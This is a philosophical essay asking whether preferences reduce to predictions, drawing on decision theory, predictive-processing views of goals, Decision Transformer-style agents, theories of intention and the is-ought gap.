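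Suppose a woman can't rank working as a nurse against working as a potter. She isn't indifferent between them, since another £500 a year for nursing wouldn't settle the matter. She gives up an offer to work as a nurse for £30,500 to become a potter, then gives up pottery to work as a nurse for £30,000. Neither swap seemed like a change for the worse, but together they cost her £500 a year. She could have avoided the loss by refusing any offer worse than one she had already given up. To follow this rule, she has to remember her past options, but she doesn't have to decide whether nursing is better than pottery.

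### Steering and choosing

A system can reliably reach a particular result without ranking results. Demski's *Selection vs Control* explains this by dividing what people call optimisation into two clusters. In selection, a process can try any option and get feedback on it, and only the final choice counts. An engineer who tests a thousand thermostat designs in a simulation and builds the best one is selecting. In control, a system such as a heat-seeking missile, Demski's main example, gets only one path through the world, and every step counts. *Control vs Selection*, a later LessWrong post, contrasts the missile with an imaginary device that can teleport you to any point in space and back, so you can find your target by trying one place after another.

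A selection process needs some way to compare the options it tries, so it has an ordering of at least those options. A controller can work with only an error signal and a way to reduce the error. Demski notes that a controller needn't contain a utility function, and that if we infer one from its behaviour, there may be no correct answer. The thermostat's five rankings are an example.

Many systems both select and control. A chess program can't take back a move, so in a real game it is a controller. But it picks each move by searching through many possible moves and evaluating them, which is selection. The program therefore has an ordering of the moves it examines. Demski thinks controllers start to seem like agents well before they contain this kind of search. A plant, for instance, achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, though it doesn't appear to contain an explicit target.

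Demski presents the distinction tentatively and suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. This would fit the thermostat. We can measure from the outside how close it keeps the room to 20 degrees, or look inside it for parts that correspond to beliefs, goals and plans, though a simple thermostat has very few.

### Goals as models

In February 2026, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested in *On Goal-Models* that people's goals are often more like a missile's target than a utility function. A goal-model is the same kind of thing as a world model, except that it represents how an agent wants the world to be. Ngo took the idea partly from predictive theories of the brain, and he likes it because it lets us talk about the distance between a belief and a goal. He calls the idea "fairly inchoate", since he doesn't know exactly what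 a world model is either.

A utility function covers every possible world but usually depends on a few simple features, such as how much of each good someone consumes. A goal-model describes the ideal in great detail but may give no way to compare most other outcomes. An architect who dreams of a great cathedral may know how each rib of the vault should meet the next, but have no idea how to score a lesser cathedral or whether she would take a 30 percent chance of one building over a 40 percent chance of another. Ngo thinks these are the wrong questions to ask her, because refusing to compromise is part of what makes an architect great.

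Steering works best for someone who is already close to her goal. A chief executive can keep a company on course by correcting small errors, but a schoolgirl who wants to be a chief executive has to choose between whole plans for becoming one. Ngo asks where she gets her criteria for choosing, and suggests that she is steering here too, towards a conception of herself, such as being a successful person. One commenter objected that something must still make some self-conceptions preferable to others. The reply was that people favour those that fit the self-conceptions they already have, which ultimately come from what their brains have rewarded in the past. That may be true, but it explains the girl's goals by reward rather than prediction.

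Another commenter compared a goal-model to a computer program and a preference ordering to a table of the program's outputs. We can sometimes work out part of the table from the program, and the program may be more useful when something unexpected happens. For example, suppose a man has devoted his life to pleasing a god and then stops believing in it. A ranking of ways to please that god would not help him, but understanding why he wanted to please it might.

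Ngo gives goals and beliefs the same format but keeps them separate, and he doesn't try to reduce wanting to expecting. He questions whether a goal has to include a ranking of everything else.

### Predicting how a winner would play

A comment under Ngo's post describes an artificial agent that acts competently without a utility function. We collect records of many games, each marked with its result, and train a model to predict every move from what came before. To make the model play, we start a new record, mark it as a win, and carry out the moves the model predicts. Chen and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer, a well-known system of this kind, in 2021.

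The model can play quite well even though it doesn't contain a utility function and we may not be able to get from it the probability that it will win. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and played it against an opponent that moved at random. A win scored 1 and a draw scored a half. Moving first, the model averaged 0.57 when it predicted ordinary play and 0.71 when they conditioned it on winning.

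The preference for winning comes from the person who marks the record as a win. The same model, with the same predictions, should play to lose if that person marks the record as a loss.

Conditioning on success also goes wrong in several ways, even when the predictions are perfect. One problem is luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a gambling game with three actions, which the players in the records chose equally often. The safe action always pays 1. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. Among the records that ended with a payoff of exactly 1, two thirds show the safe action and one third show this gamble. A model conditioned on a payoff of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and on average it gets

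2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data wouldn't help, because records of successful gambles leave out the failures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that methods like this find the best policy only under strict conditions, including that the environment has almost no randomness.

Paster and colleagues solve this by grouping the records so that a record's group doesn't depend on luck, then conditioning on each group's average payoff. In their tests, this raised the score in the gambling game from −0.02 to the maximum of 1. Using average payoffs also reintroduces much of expected utility theory, because calculating them requires saying how bad each bad result is.

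Another problem is that the model predicts its own later moves badly. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time whatever she plays next. Every other sequence loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds. Suppose the records come from people who played at random. Those who started with a heart won half the time, but those who started with a diamond won only a quarter of the time, because most of them then played a heart. Only a third of the winners therefore started with a diamond, and the model starts with one a third of the time. It would win every game it started with a diamond, since it would always play two more. It usually starts with a heart because the people in the records usually failed to follow a first diamond with two more.

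Training the model again on its own games fixes this. It now wins every game that starts with a diamond and half of those that start with a heart, so each round of training doubles the odds of a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. After ten rounds, the model starts with a diamond 99.8 percent of the time. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any finite problem of this type, as long as the original players sometimes tried every action.

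A third failure comes from information the model lacks. Suppose an expert trader can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, and always buys or sells accordingly. A model trained only on her trades and profits learns that every trade makes money. When it trades for itself, it picks at random, predicts a profit, and loses half the time. Douglas and colleagues produced the same delusion with a padlock, using records of experts who знew the full code when the model did not. Retraining reduced their measure of the delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but the rate at which the model opened the lock rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent.

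After enough retraining, the card-playing model acts as if it were maximising its probability of winning, even though nobody has given it a utility function. But a game that can only be won or lost never requires a trade-off.

### Two flawed cathedrals

The best argument for preference orderings is that people often can't have what they want most and must choose between imperfect results. Suppose Ngo's architect wants a nave 60 metres long and a spire 100 metres high, but she is running out of money. She can finish the nave and stop the spire at 60 metres, or finish the spire and stop the nave at 30 metres. She could try to pick whichever is closer to her ideal.

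| Plan | Metres missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full nave, short spire | 40 | 40% of the spire |
| Short nave, full spire | 30 | 50% of the nave |

In metres, the cathedral with the short nave is closer. By the share of each part that is missing, the one with the short spire is closer. Her picture of the perfect cathedral doesn't determine which measure to use. She has to decide how much a metre of nave matters compared with a metre of spire, and that means comparing imperfect cathedrals. (A richer goal-model might help her. If she wanted a long nave so that the whole town could fit inside, and a tall spire only because it would look splendid, she has a reason to finish the nave.)

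Risk makes the problem harder because she also needs to know how much better one result is than another. A builder offers her a cheap, untested design for the vault that would leave enough money to finish everything. It has a 0.7 chance of standing, and otherwise the whole building will collapse. If the ideal cathedral has a utility of 1 and a ruin has a utility of 0, the untested vault has an expected utility of 0.7. She should build the cathedral with the short spire if its utility is 0.8, but take the risk if its utility is 0.6. The three results are ranked the same way in both cases, so even a complete ranking isn't enough to decide. If she only steered towards her ideal, she would choose the untested vault even if it had a 1 percent chance of standing, since the safe plan has no chance of producing the ideal cathedral.

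One LessWrong commenter made a similar case against the thread's defender of the content claim, who thought that people mostly act to keep their feelings within a tolerable range. The commenter asked what such a person does when several options would keep everything within the range, or when none would. He argued that nobody can make consistent decisions without comparing options on a single scale. The defender replied that human preferences are only partly ordered, and that there is no point in working out which pliers you would rather have your fingernails pulled out with unless you are going to face that choice.

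Both have a point. The architect has to choose, and for her choices to make sense together, she needs to weigh naves against spires in roughly the same way each time. But she may not have compared them before the money ran out, and one comparison doesn't give her a ranking of every possible building. The mathematician Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, even as an ideal of rationality. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) consider incomplete preferences ubiquitous in ordinary life and argue for revising decision theory so that it can guide people who have them.

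Suppose the architect finishes the nave, and ten years later, on another project with the same budget and the same ideal, she finishes the spire instead. Her tastes may have changed. But if she had no settled view either time, no single ordering explains both choices, even though she relied on the same excellent model of how stone behaves.

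## Can a prediction about one's own action serve as a decision?

Predictions about people can affect what they do, especially when people make them about themselves, whereas the architect's predictions about stone don't affect the stone. Someone who says "I will go to the party" seems to be both predicting that she will go and deciding to go, and believing it helps make it true. If a prediction can ever replace a preference, it should be able to do so in this case.

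### Two accurate forecasts

A friend has invited the woman in the cold flat to a party. If she expects to go, she tells the host, gets dressed and catches the eight o'clock bus. If she expects to stay in, she puts on her pyjamas and starts cooking. Suppose the bus always runs, and she sets out if she thinks she is more likely than not to get to the party and stays at home otherwise.

Whether she is certain that she will go or certain that she will stay, she will be right. Each forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it is still correct after she allows for its effect on her. Evidence can't determine which one she should adopt. If she starts out 60 percent confident of going and then allows for the effect of her confidence, she moves to 100 percent, but if she starts at 40 percent, she moves to 0. So correcting her forecast only turns a slight initial leaning into a certainty.

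We might let her adopt whichever forecast will turn out more accurate. If the bus is reliable, both are equally accurate. But suppose the bus breaks down one night in ten, and we measure a forecast's error by squaring the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if she gets to the party and 0 if she doesn't.

Expect to go: forecast 0.9, average error 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09
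Expect to stay: forecast 0, average error 0

Accuracy now favours staying in, however much she likes parties, because her own flat is more predictable than the bus. This is the dark room problem again, and she leaves the flat only if the decision also takes into account how much she would enjoy the party. If the party has a utility of 10 and an evening at home has 4, setting out is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, which is more than 4, so she goes.

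A predictive theorist could call the party a stubborn prediction, but would again have to explain why she holds it. Preference plays a larger role here than in an ordinary forecast, because her evidence leaves two possible forecasts about the party and she needs some other way to choose between them. When she forecasts tonight's frost, her evidence supports one probability, which her wishes shouldn't change.

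### Intentions as beliefs

Anscombe, who imagined the shopper and the detective, began *Intention* (1957) by contrasting "I am going to be sick," which is usually a prediction, with "I am going to take a walk," which usually expresses an intention, although the grammar is the same. A student who says she is going to fail an exam may be estimating her chances or announcing that she means to fail. We can find out by asking her why. If she is predicting, she will give evidence, such as how little she has studied. If she intends to fail, she will say why she wants to, such as to get out of a course her parents chose.

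Anscombe accepted that one sentence can both make a prediction and express a decision. When a doctor tells a patient, in front of a nurse, that the nurse will take him to the operating theatre, the doctor expresses a decision, gives the nurse an order and informs the patient. But it's less clear that a single state of mind can be both a prediction and a decision.

The philosopher David Velleman argued in *Practical Reflection* (1989) that a prediction about one's own action can serve as a decision. On his theory, an intention is a belief that one will do something, adopted because adopting it will make it true. In one of his examples, someone walking up Fifth Avenue suddenly can't remember why and stops. Velleman thinks people stop because they want to understand what they are doing. He thinks the same desire leads them to do what they already expect to do, since anything else would puzzle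 them. So someone who concludes that she will go to a party then has a motive for going.

Before someone decides whether to go to a party, she has what Velleman calls epistemic freedom. She may believe that she will go or that she won't without waiting for evidence, because either belief would be true if she adopted it. Velleman uses this to answer Paul Grice's worry that believing one will do something because one wants to is wishful thinking. Her belief that she will go can lead her to go, whereas a hopeful forecast of sunshine can't affect the weather.

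One objection is that people can intend to do something without believing they will succeed. Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on a page in order to make ten legible carbon copies. He isn't confident that he is making all ten, but if he succeeds, he has made them intentionally. Velleman's defenders could say that the man strictly intends only to press hard, which he does believe he is doing. But this reply leaves out the ten copies, which are his reason for pressing hard.

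There are also self-fulfilling beliefs that aren't intentions, such as a tennis player's expectation that he will double-fault. A defender can answer that the player didn't adopt the belief in order to make it true. This is a good answer, but it relies on the person's aim to distinguish intentions from other self-fulfilling beliefs.

Velleman's mechanism also depends on desire, because people do what they expect to do only if they want to understand themselves. That desire alone doesn't favour going to the party, since the woman would understand herself equally well if she expected to stay in and did. Velleman can add that going makes more sense to her because she likes parties, but then her preferences help determine which belief she adopts. His theory could therefore be right about intentions without reducing preferences to predictions.

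### Forecasting a choice while making it

If deciding were forecasting, the woman should be able to say, while still making up her mind, how likely she is to go. Isaac Levi thought she couldn't, because he held that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, he discusses a strong version of this thesis, in which a person who is choosing assigns no probabilities to her options, and a weak version, in which she only avoids assigning them probabilities of 0 or 1.

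One argument for the strong version is about betting. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the bets they will accept. Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* why this method fails for a choice that someone is making now. Suppose the party is worth £10 to the woman and an evening at home £4. We offer her a £5 ticket that pays £20 if she stays in. If she were 90 percent sure of going, the ticket should be worth only £2 to her, so she should refuse it. But she can buy the ticket and stay in, which would be worth £19 to her after paying for the ticket, compared with £10 for the party.

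Go without the ticket: £10
Buy the ticket and stay in: £4 + £20 − £5 = £19

If she buys it, we learn about her preferences but not about how likely she thought she was to go. Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that the offer may change the probability it was supposed to measure, and that this wouldn't show she had no probability before the offer.

Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) argues against the thesis. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes his argument that people who are deliberating are uncertain about what they will do, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. They also tend to have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers have, so it would be odd if only the onlookers could forecast them. And if people couldn't assign probabilities to their own choices, some other probabilities would be missing too. Hájek imagines choosing between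 a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq when he believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going there, he can't assign one to her worrying.

Liu and Price think such gaps are harmless. In their example, Miss Marple is 75 percent confident that the butler did it until she finds new evidence at lunch. While she thinks it over in the garden, she has no settled opinion, and reporting the old figure would be misleading. Deliberating about what to do could create the same kind of gap.

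Liu and Price also give a deeper reason, taken from the philosopher Richard Moran. When someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather and not about your own mind. In their example, the owner of a guest house asks whether you will have toast this morning, and then whether you expect to order it. You can only sensibly answer the second question by answering the first. They accept that you could remember an earlier forecast, or carry a phone that predicts your breakfasts, but they think much of the dispute is about whether to call these predictions your own degrees of belief.

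Both sides can agree that expecting to do something is not a reason to do it, which is the point that matters most for the reduction. James Joyce thinks people can have beliefs about the acts they are considering, but he still calls it fallacious to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. If he is right, the woman may assign a 90 percent probability to going, but that gives her no reason to go.

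In *Deliberation and prediction*, the philosopher Katia Vavova also doubts that deliberation makes prediction impossible, but thinks it complicates matters. Following an example of Berislav Marušić's, she compares two would-be marathon runners. One has kept 30 percent of her past exercise resolutions. The other would certainly do the training but has a 30 percent chance of getting a place in the race, by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, yet the first can decide to keep training, while the second can't decide to win the lottery. The first runner should use her poor record to plan, perhaps by finding people to train with, but she shouldn't treat her perseverance as a matter of luck. So we can't tell from a 30 percent forecast alone whether there is anything to decide.

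### Being certain and still deciding

Philosophers usually discuss unwelcome predictions about oneself. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, looks at "happy cases", in which people predict they will do what they have good reason to do. Someone may be certain that she will accept a job or marry her partner, and her best friend, who knows what she cares about, may be certain of it for the same reasons.

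Hieronymi wants to show that such certainty doesn't prevent a real decision. An opponent might say that the person is certain only because she has already decided, so Hieronymi imagines someone whose friend confidently tells her that she will adopt a child. She trusts her friend and believes the prediction, and perhaps makes some plans based on it, but she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. She doesn't need to forget the prediction as she slowly comes to a decision, and each step towards adopting only confirms that her friend knows her well.

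This counts against the view that deliberation excludes prediction, unless we refuse to call her confidence a belief. It also counts against treating every confident prediction about one's own action as a decision, because she is already certain that she will adopt, though she hasn't yet decided to. A defender of Velleman would say that her belief isn't an intention, because it rests on her friend's word and not on the belief's own power to make her adopt.

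Whether a person is certain of an outcome doesn't determine whether it depends on her. Hieronymi gives the example of a genetic condition with a 30 percent chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does. The patient doesn't know whether the condition will become fatal, but she has nothing to decide about that risk. The woman in the adoption case knows what will happen only because she knows that she will decide, so the outcome still depends on her.

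In Hieronymi's most extreme case, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but she writes that "your prediction, alone, will not get you walking". To walk intentionally, you have to decide to walk, for some reason that counts in favour of it. You might set off early because you know you are going to walk anyway and would rather not wait. The prediction then helps you to decide, but only together with a preference for not waiting.

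Relying on a prediction in this way can also be a bad excuse. Hieronymi discusses Stephen White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now, while doing so will make him popular. In another version, Pierre tells it now because he expects to blurt it out later if he doesn't, when it would do his friend more harm. He makes much the same prediction in both versions, but he has a decent reason for telling only in the second. Jean-Paul Sartre described a different fault, which he called bad faith, in which people pretend that a prediction leaves them no decision to make.

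### Believing in something

At an early test session for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, Anna Salamon asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". At first she thought they had misunderstood what beliefs are for. *Believing In* (2024), her LessWrong post, argues that they were sensibly doing something else. She compares a belief to a bet on a result that the bet doesn't affect, and believing in something to backing a Kickstarter project, where the money helps the project happen. Someone who believes in a bakery puts effort into it, or thinks that effort put into it will be worthwhile.

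It makes sense to prefer believing in good things, but not to forecast rain because it would be welcome. Salamon's best example is writing a difficult email. She may "believe in" finishing it in about three hours while expecting it to take longer, since the phone may ring or she may notice that she is confused. She can use the target to decide how long to spend on each word and paragraph. A realistic estimate of ten hours would be a worse guide, since much of that time allows for things going wrong. Salamon says she needed about twenty hours of practice at hard games to learn to try her hardest to win while expecting to lose.

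She also distinguishes believing in a project from deceiving people about it. If a chief executive exaggerates his company's chances, investors would change their minds once they learned how he got his figures. But if he describes a plan that he thinks deserves their effort, they could know exactly why he described it and still want to join.

Two readers drew opposite conclusions about active inference. One thought that people use similar words for expecting and steering because the two are the same process in the brain. The other suggested representing what people "believe in" as a preference distribution, separate from their prediction distribution. Salamon's email fits the second suggestion better, since her target is three hours and her forecast is more than three.

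Salamon later commented that she had once considered self-fulfilling beliefs an uninteresting edge case, but had come to think that people organise most complicated action through them. A commenter under *Believing In* described the same two fixed points as the party example, but added that an agent that predicted inaction would switch once not acting seemed worse than being wrong. To switch, the agent has to compare how bad the results would be, which a forecast doesn't do.

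### Keeping goals out of forecasts

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants a stricter separation between beliefs and plans. The post *little echo* quotes his rule: "Beliefs are for being true. Use them for nothing else." He says that if you need something good to happen, you should use a plan.

In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), Yudkowsky describes a technique that looks like a self-fulfilling prediction. He says he can get out of bed by putting an image of himself getting up into the part of his mind that stores his plans for movement. The image feels like a prediction, but he calls it a "pseudo-prediction" whose function is to control his body. He says he isn't raising his estimate of how likely he is to get up.

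Yudkowsky thinks evolution reused some of the brain's predictive machinery for control, much as human metabolism uses superoxide, a dangerously reactive chemical, as a signal. He considers this an accident of biology, not evidence that prediction and planning are the same thing. He points out that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, kept them entirely separate and played well. Deep Blue shows that an agent can plan without mixing the two, but not how human brains work, and Yudkowsky's account of getting up is close to the active inference account of movement. His evidence for it is introspection, which he doubts most readers will share.

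A commenter replied that planning and prediction are easy to separate when there are only a few options. But someone writing a blog post who faces twenty yes-or-no choices about its contents has over a million possible versions. She can't compare them all, so she makes the choices one at a time. To decide whether to write for readers like Alice or readers like Bob, she has to predict whether the post will contain a certain idea. Yet she treats that same question as a decision when she considers whether to include the idea. Another commenter added that these predictions and decisions depend on each other, and that the difficulty may grow with intelligence, because a more intelligent agent is harder to predict, even for itself.

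This is a good reason to expect intelligent agents to keep switching between forecasting their choices and making them. But the writer still treats the idea as a likely part of the post while she chooses her readers, and asks whether it would make the post better when she reaches the idea.

A LessWrong post from March 2026 argues that letting goals influence forecasts makes both worse. According to the post, people imagine possible futures in order to choose between actions. If someone can't bear to imagine a future without the thing she wants, the easiest way to avoid it is to treat that future as improbable. She then fails to prepare for dangers she could have foreseen, which was also Demski's worry about the person who plans around her hopes. The post recommends simulating the future with as little bias as possible, including the parts that seem terrible, and choosing only what to do now.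 The argument rests mostly on the writer's observation of people, so it is a plausible warning more than a finding.

When a forecast is self-fulfilling, the woman can't find the one correct probability of going to the party and then decide what to do, but she doesn't need that probability to follow the advice. She can ask how likely she is to get there if she sets out, and how likely if she doesn't. The answers are 0.9 and 0, and neither depends on what she wants or on which action she expects to choose. Ramsey similarly noted in 1929 that someone can have a degree of belief in a result given an act without having a definite degree of belief that she will perform the act.

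We can treat Salamon's email the same way. Suppose the email would take her five hours if she aimed for three and eleven if she aimed for ten. She can forecast both times accurately before she chooses a target, and she aims for three because she would rather finish before dinner.

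## What does the distinction between "is" and "ought" rule out?

The woman aims to finish her email in three hours because she would rather be done before dinner. Her forecasts and her preference explain this aim, but they don't settle whether she ought to have it. Perhaps the email is to a grieving friend and deserves the whole evening. Many philosophers think no further fact about her mind could settle the question by itself, and they usually trace this idea to one paragraph by Hume.

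In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (book 3, part 1, section 1), Hume complains that writers on morality begin with ordinary statements about God or human affairs that use "is" and "is not", then switch without warning to "ought" and "ought not". "Ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", so he thinks these writers should explain how they deduce it from statements of an entirely different kind. Gillian Russell quotes the central part of this passage in *How to Prove Hume's Law*.

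Philosophers have drawn three theses from this complaint. The inference thesis, which is the is-ought gap in the strict sense, holds that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what ought to be. The definition thesis holds that nobody can define "ought" or "good" in purely factual terms. The constitution thesis, which is about the world rather than words or arguments, holds that no moral fact consists in natural facts, such as facts about pleasure, survival or the brain.

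Hume also claimed that beliefs can't move anyone without a desire, which is a different claim from any of these. The forum post *Sam Harris and the Is–Ought Gap* shows how easily it is confused with them. According to the post, someone who wants to persuade you to do something should find facts that motivate you, and the word "ought" only helps you follow the argument. If you remain unmoved, the persuader chose the wrong facts or you misunderstood them. This may be good advice about persuasion, but a swindler can also find facts that motivate people to hand over their savings, and that doesn't show that they ought to. Someone can also follow a valid argument that she ought to visit her parents and still not go.

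### Tea-drinkers and New Zealanders

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior, himself a New Zealander, published an apparent counterexample to the inference thesis. It has two halves.

Tea-drinking is common in England.
So tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid, because "A or B" follows from A. If the conclusion counts as a claim about what ought to be, Prior has derived an "ought" from an "is". If it counts as a factual claim, he can use it as a premise:

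Tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
Tea-drinking is not common in England.
So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, and its conclusion is certainly about what ought to be. Whichever way we classify the "or" sentence, one of the two arguments seems to derive an "ought" from an "is".

One reply, in a review of Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, is that the "ought" in the first half is idle, because the argument would be just as valid if it were about pampering New Zealanders instead of shooting them. The philosopher Charles Pigden makes this part of a general view of logic, on which a valid argument can introduce a new subject only idly. Russell reports that Pigden thinks the same rule stops us from deriving conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them.

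Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, point out that arguments like Prior's can also be made against principles that hardly anyone doubts, such as the principle that we can't deduce the future from the present. If it is raining now, it follows that at some later time it will be true that it has rained. Nobody thinks this lets us predict the weather, so Restall and Russell looked for one repair that would cover all such cases.

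The repair treats "ought" as depending on a standard. A standard marks some of the ways the world could be as superb, and something ought to happen if it happens in every superb world. Suppose the woman expects a frost and wants her parents' pipes to survive it. On one standard, she drives over to drain the pipes in every superb world, while on another, she stays at home and finishes her email in every superb world. Her expectation and her preference are the same on both standards, but "she ought to drain the pipes" is true only on the first, so it can't follow from facts about what she expects and prefers.

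In 2010 Restall and Russell counted a sentence as normative only if, whenever it is true, some change of standard would make it false. Prior's "or" sentence isn't normative by this test, because if tea-drinking is common, the sentence is true on every standard. It isn't purely factual either, because if tea-drinking is rare, its truth depends on the standard. So neither half of Prior's example is an inference from purely factual premises to a normative conclusion.

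Two critics thought this repair too narrow. According to Russell, Peter Vranas objected that it doesn't address whether mixed sentences follow from factual ones. "If tea-drinking isn't common in England, all New Zealanders ought to be shot" is the kind of premise one would have to add to conclude that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, so we would expect it to count as normative. Gerhard Schurz objected that the repair left out arguments that combine "ought" with "can" or "must". Many philosophers believe that people ought to do only what they can do. If so, the fact that the woman's cabin has no heater she could switch on entails that it is not the case that she ought to switch one on. In *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, Vranas (2010) adds that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", and concludes that the inference thesis as Restall and Russell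 state it is false.

Russell's later version accepts these exceptions. A sentence now counts as normative if a change of standard could alter its truth in at least one case, which makes Prior's "or" sentence normative. Factual premises entail a normative conclusion only if their truth guarantees that no change of standard could make the conclusion false. To prove this, suppose the premises are true and some change of standard would make the conclusion false. The premises stay true after the change because they are factual, so there is a case with true premises and a false conclusion, and the argument is invalid. The first half of Prior's example falls under the exception, and the second half has a normative premise.

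The exception for "can" has some bearing on the normative claim, since it allows facts about what is possible for an agent to cancel an obligation. Predictions of what the agent will do are different, because a woman who is 99 percent sure that she will stay in bed can still get up.

Russell's theorem is also weaker than it may look. It lets the standard vary while every natural fact stays the same. Someone who thinks that moral facts consist in natural facts will say that this is not really possible, just as a glass can't really contain H2O without containing water. But "the glass contains water" still doesn't follow from "the glass contains H2O" by logic alone, because logic can treat the two words as independent unless we add the premise that water is H2O. The inference thesis could be true for the same reason, and it would then be no evidence for the constitution thesis.

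### Moore's open question

The best-known argument for the definition thesis comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" meant "pleasant", asking "this is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as pointless as asking "he is a bachelor, but is he married?" The first question isn't pointless, because someone who understands both words can still wonder about the answer. Moore thought the question would stay open whatever replaced "pleasant", and concluded that goodness is not identical to any such property.

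One weakness of the open-question argument is that correct definitions aren't always obvious. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how to define knowledge, and if one of their definitions is right, competent speakers have doubted it. So an open question is some evidence against a definition but doesn't refute it.

A more serious problem is that two terms can differ in meaning and still name the same thing. In 1700, a person could know what "water" meant without knowing that water is H2O. The question was open until chemists settled it by investigating water. Moral facts might likewise consist in natural facts that nobody could discover by thinking about the word "ought". Moore's argument may therefore support the definition thesis, but it doesn't establish the constitution thesis.

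Still, the comparison with water is incomplete, because chemists already agreed which liquid they were analysing, while people may not agree on what "ought" refers to. Suppose one community uses "ought" for whatever makes people happiest and another uses it for whatever keeps a promise. Each might correctly identify the natural facts its own word refers to, but someone who knew both languages could still wonder which word to be guided by. Tisthammer (2026), in *Folk Moral Semantics, Moral Naturalism, and Moral Descriptivism*, argues that whether morality is wholly part of the natural world depends partly on what we mean by "morality", and it is hard to see how a brain scan could settle what we mean.

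We can also ask Moore's question about the identity claim. "Her brain predicts warmth so firmly that her body moves to make it true, but does she want to be warm?" This question seems open too, which suggests that "wanting" doesn't mean "predicting stubbornly". But Andy Clark and others who defend the identity claim are offering a discovery about minds, like the discovery that water is H2O. The evidence from addiction and from reaching for a mug bears on whether they are right, but the fact that the question is open does not.

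### Which of the four claims are in danger?

"This woman prefers warmth" is an "is" statement. She would still prefer warmth even if different worlds were good. A theorist who says her preference is nothing but a prediction is therefore explaining one fact by another. Hume's objection to deriving "ought" from "is" doesn't apply until the theorist goes on to say what she ought to do.

| Thesis | Content, format and identity claims | Normative claim |
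|---|---|---|
| Inference | Unaffected | Needs a premise connecting predictions with what she ought to do |
| Definition | Unaffected | That premise can't be a definition of "ought" |
| Constitution | Unaffected | Her predictions could settle what she ought to do only through a separate moral truth |

The middle column has one complication. If a desire is by definition a state that the world ought to fit, then "she desires warmth" already contains an "ought", and all three theses would threaten the identity claim too. Anyone who hopes to reduce desires to predictions therefore has good reason to prefer the causal account of direction of fit.

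Nothing in the right-hand column shows that the normative claim is false. Some believe that people ought to do whatever satisfies their preferences, which would supply the missing premise. But they have to defend that belief against ordinary moral objections, such as the case of a man who prefers revenge, and learning that his preference is a prediction wouldn't help them do so.

### Hearts that don't do what they are supposed to

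Smith (2018), in *From Knowledge of Our Existence to Normative Knowledge*, denies that there is any general gap between "is" and "ought". Suppose a doctor wonders why your heart isn't doing what it is supposed to do. A heart's function is to keep enough blood moving through the body, so we can rank hearts from those that pump well to those that don't pump at all, and a heart near the bottom is defective. We have moved from what a heart is to what it is supposed to do, apparently without any moral premise.

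The "supposed to" in this example expresses a real standard for judging a thing as a member of its kind, even if nobody should want things of that kind. Functions and goals both supply standards, but a standard doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to meet it. A thumbscrew that doesn't hurt is defective, but its owner ought not to mend it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees is supposed to switch the boiler on at 19, even if the family has gone on holiday.

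Smith proposes that the relevant norms come from the kind "agent". The philosopher Philippa Foot looked for them in the kind "human being", but Smith objects that we know we are human only by observation, whereas he thinks we can know these norms without it. On his account, an agent is something that can know the world it lives in and satisfy its desires there. Acting also requires some ability to fit means to ends. Agents can have these capacities to different degrees, so we can rank them, and an agent has reason to do what her ideal counterpart would want her to do.

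One of his examples is about a man called John, who wants to get stronger and also wants knowledge, but can't lift weights and read at the same time. Suppose we give John's desire for strength a value of 10 and his desire for knowledge a value of 8. Suppose also that he is 50 percent confident that lifting weights would make him stronger and 90 percent confident that reading would teach him something.

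Lift weights: 0.5 × 10 = 5
Read: 0.9 × 8 = 7.2

If John is fully rational about means and ends, he would rather read than lift weights, even though he cares more about strength. If he lifts weights anyway, he falls short as an agent.

Smith admits that this "ought" is modest. If John wanted revenge instead of knowledge, the same calculation would imply that he ought to take revenge. Smith believes that ideal agents would also care about recognisably moral ends, but he defers the argument for that. Without it, his account covers only what people ought to do given what they already want.

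It also has to include those wants, since Smith accepts the Humean account of action. If we ranked people only by how accurately they predict, the woman in the cabin would score as well for correctly expecting a cold night under her blanket as for correctly expecting a warm one by the fire. To conclude that she should light the fire, a predictive theorist has to rank her by how well she fulfils her stubborn predictions, which function as desires.

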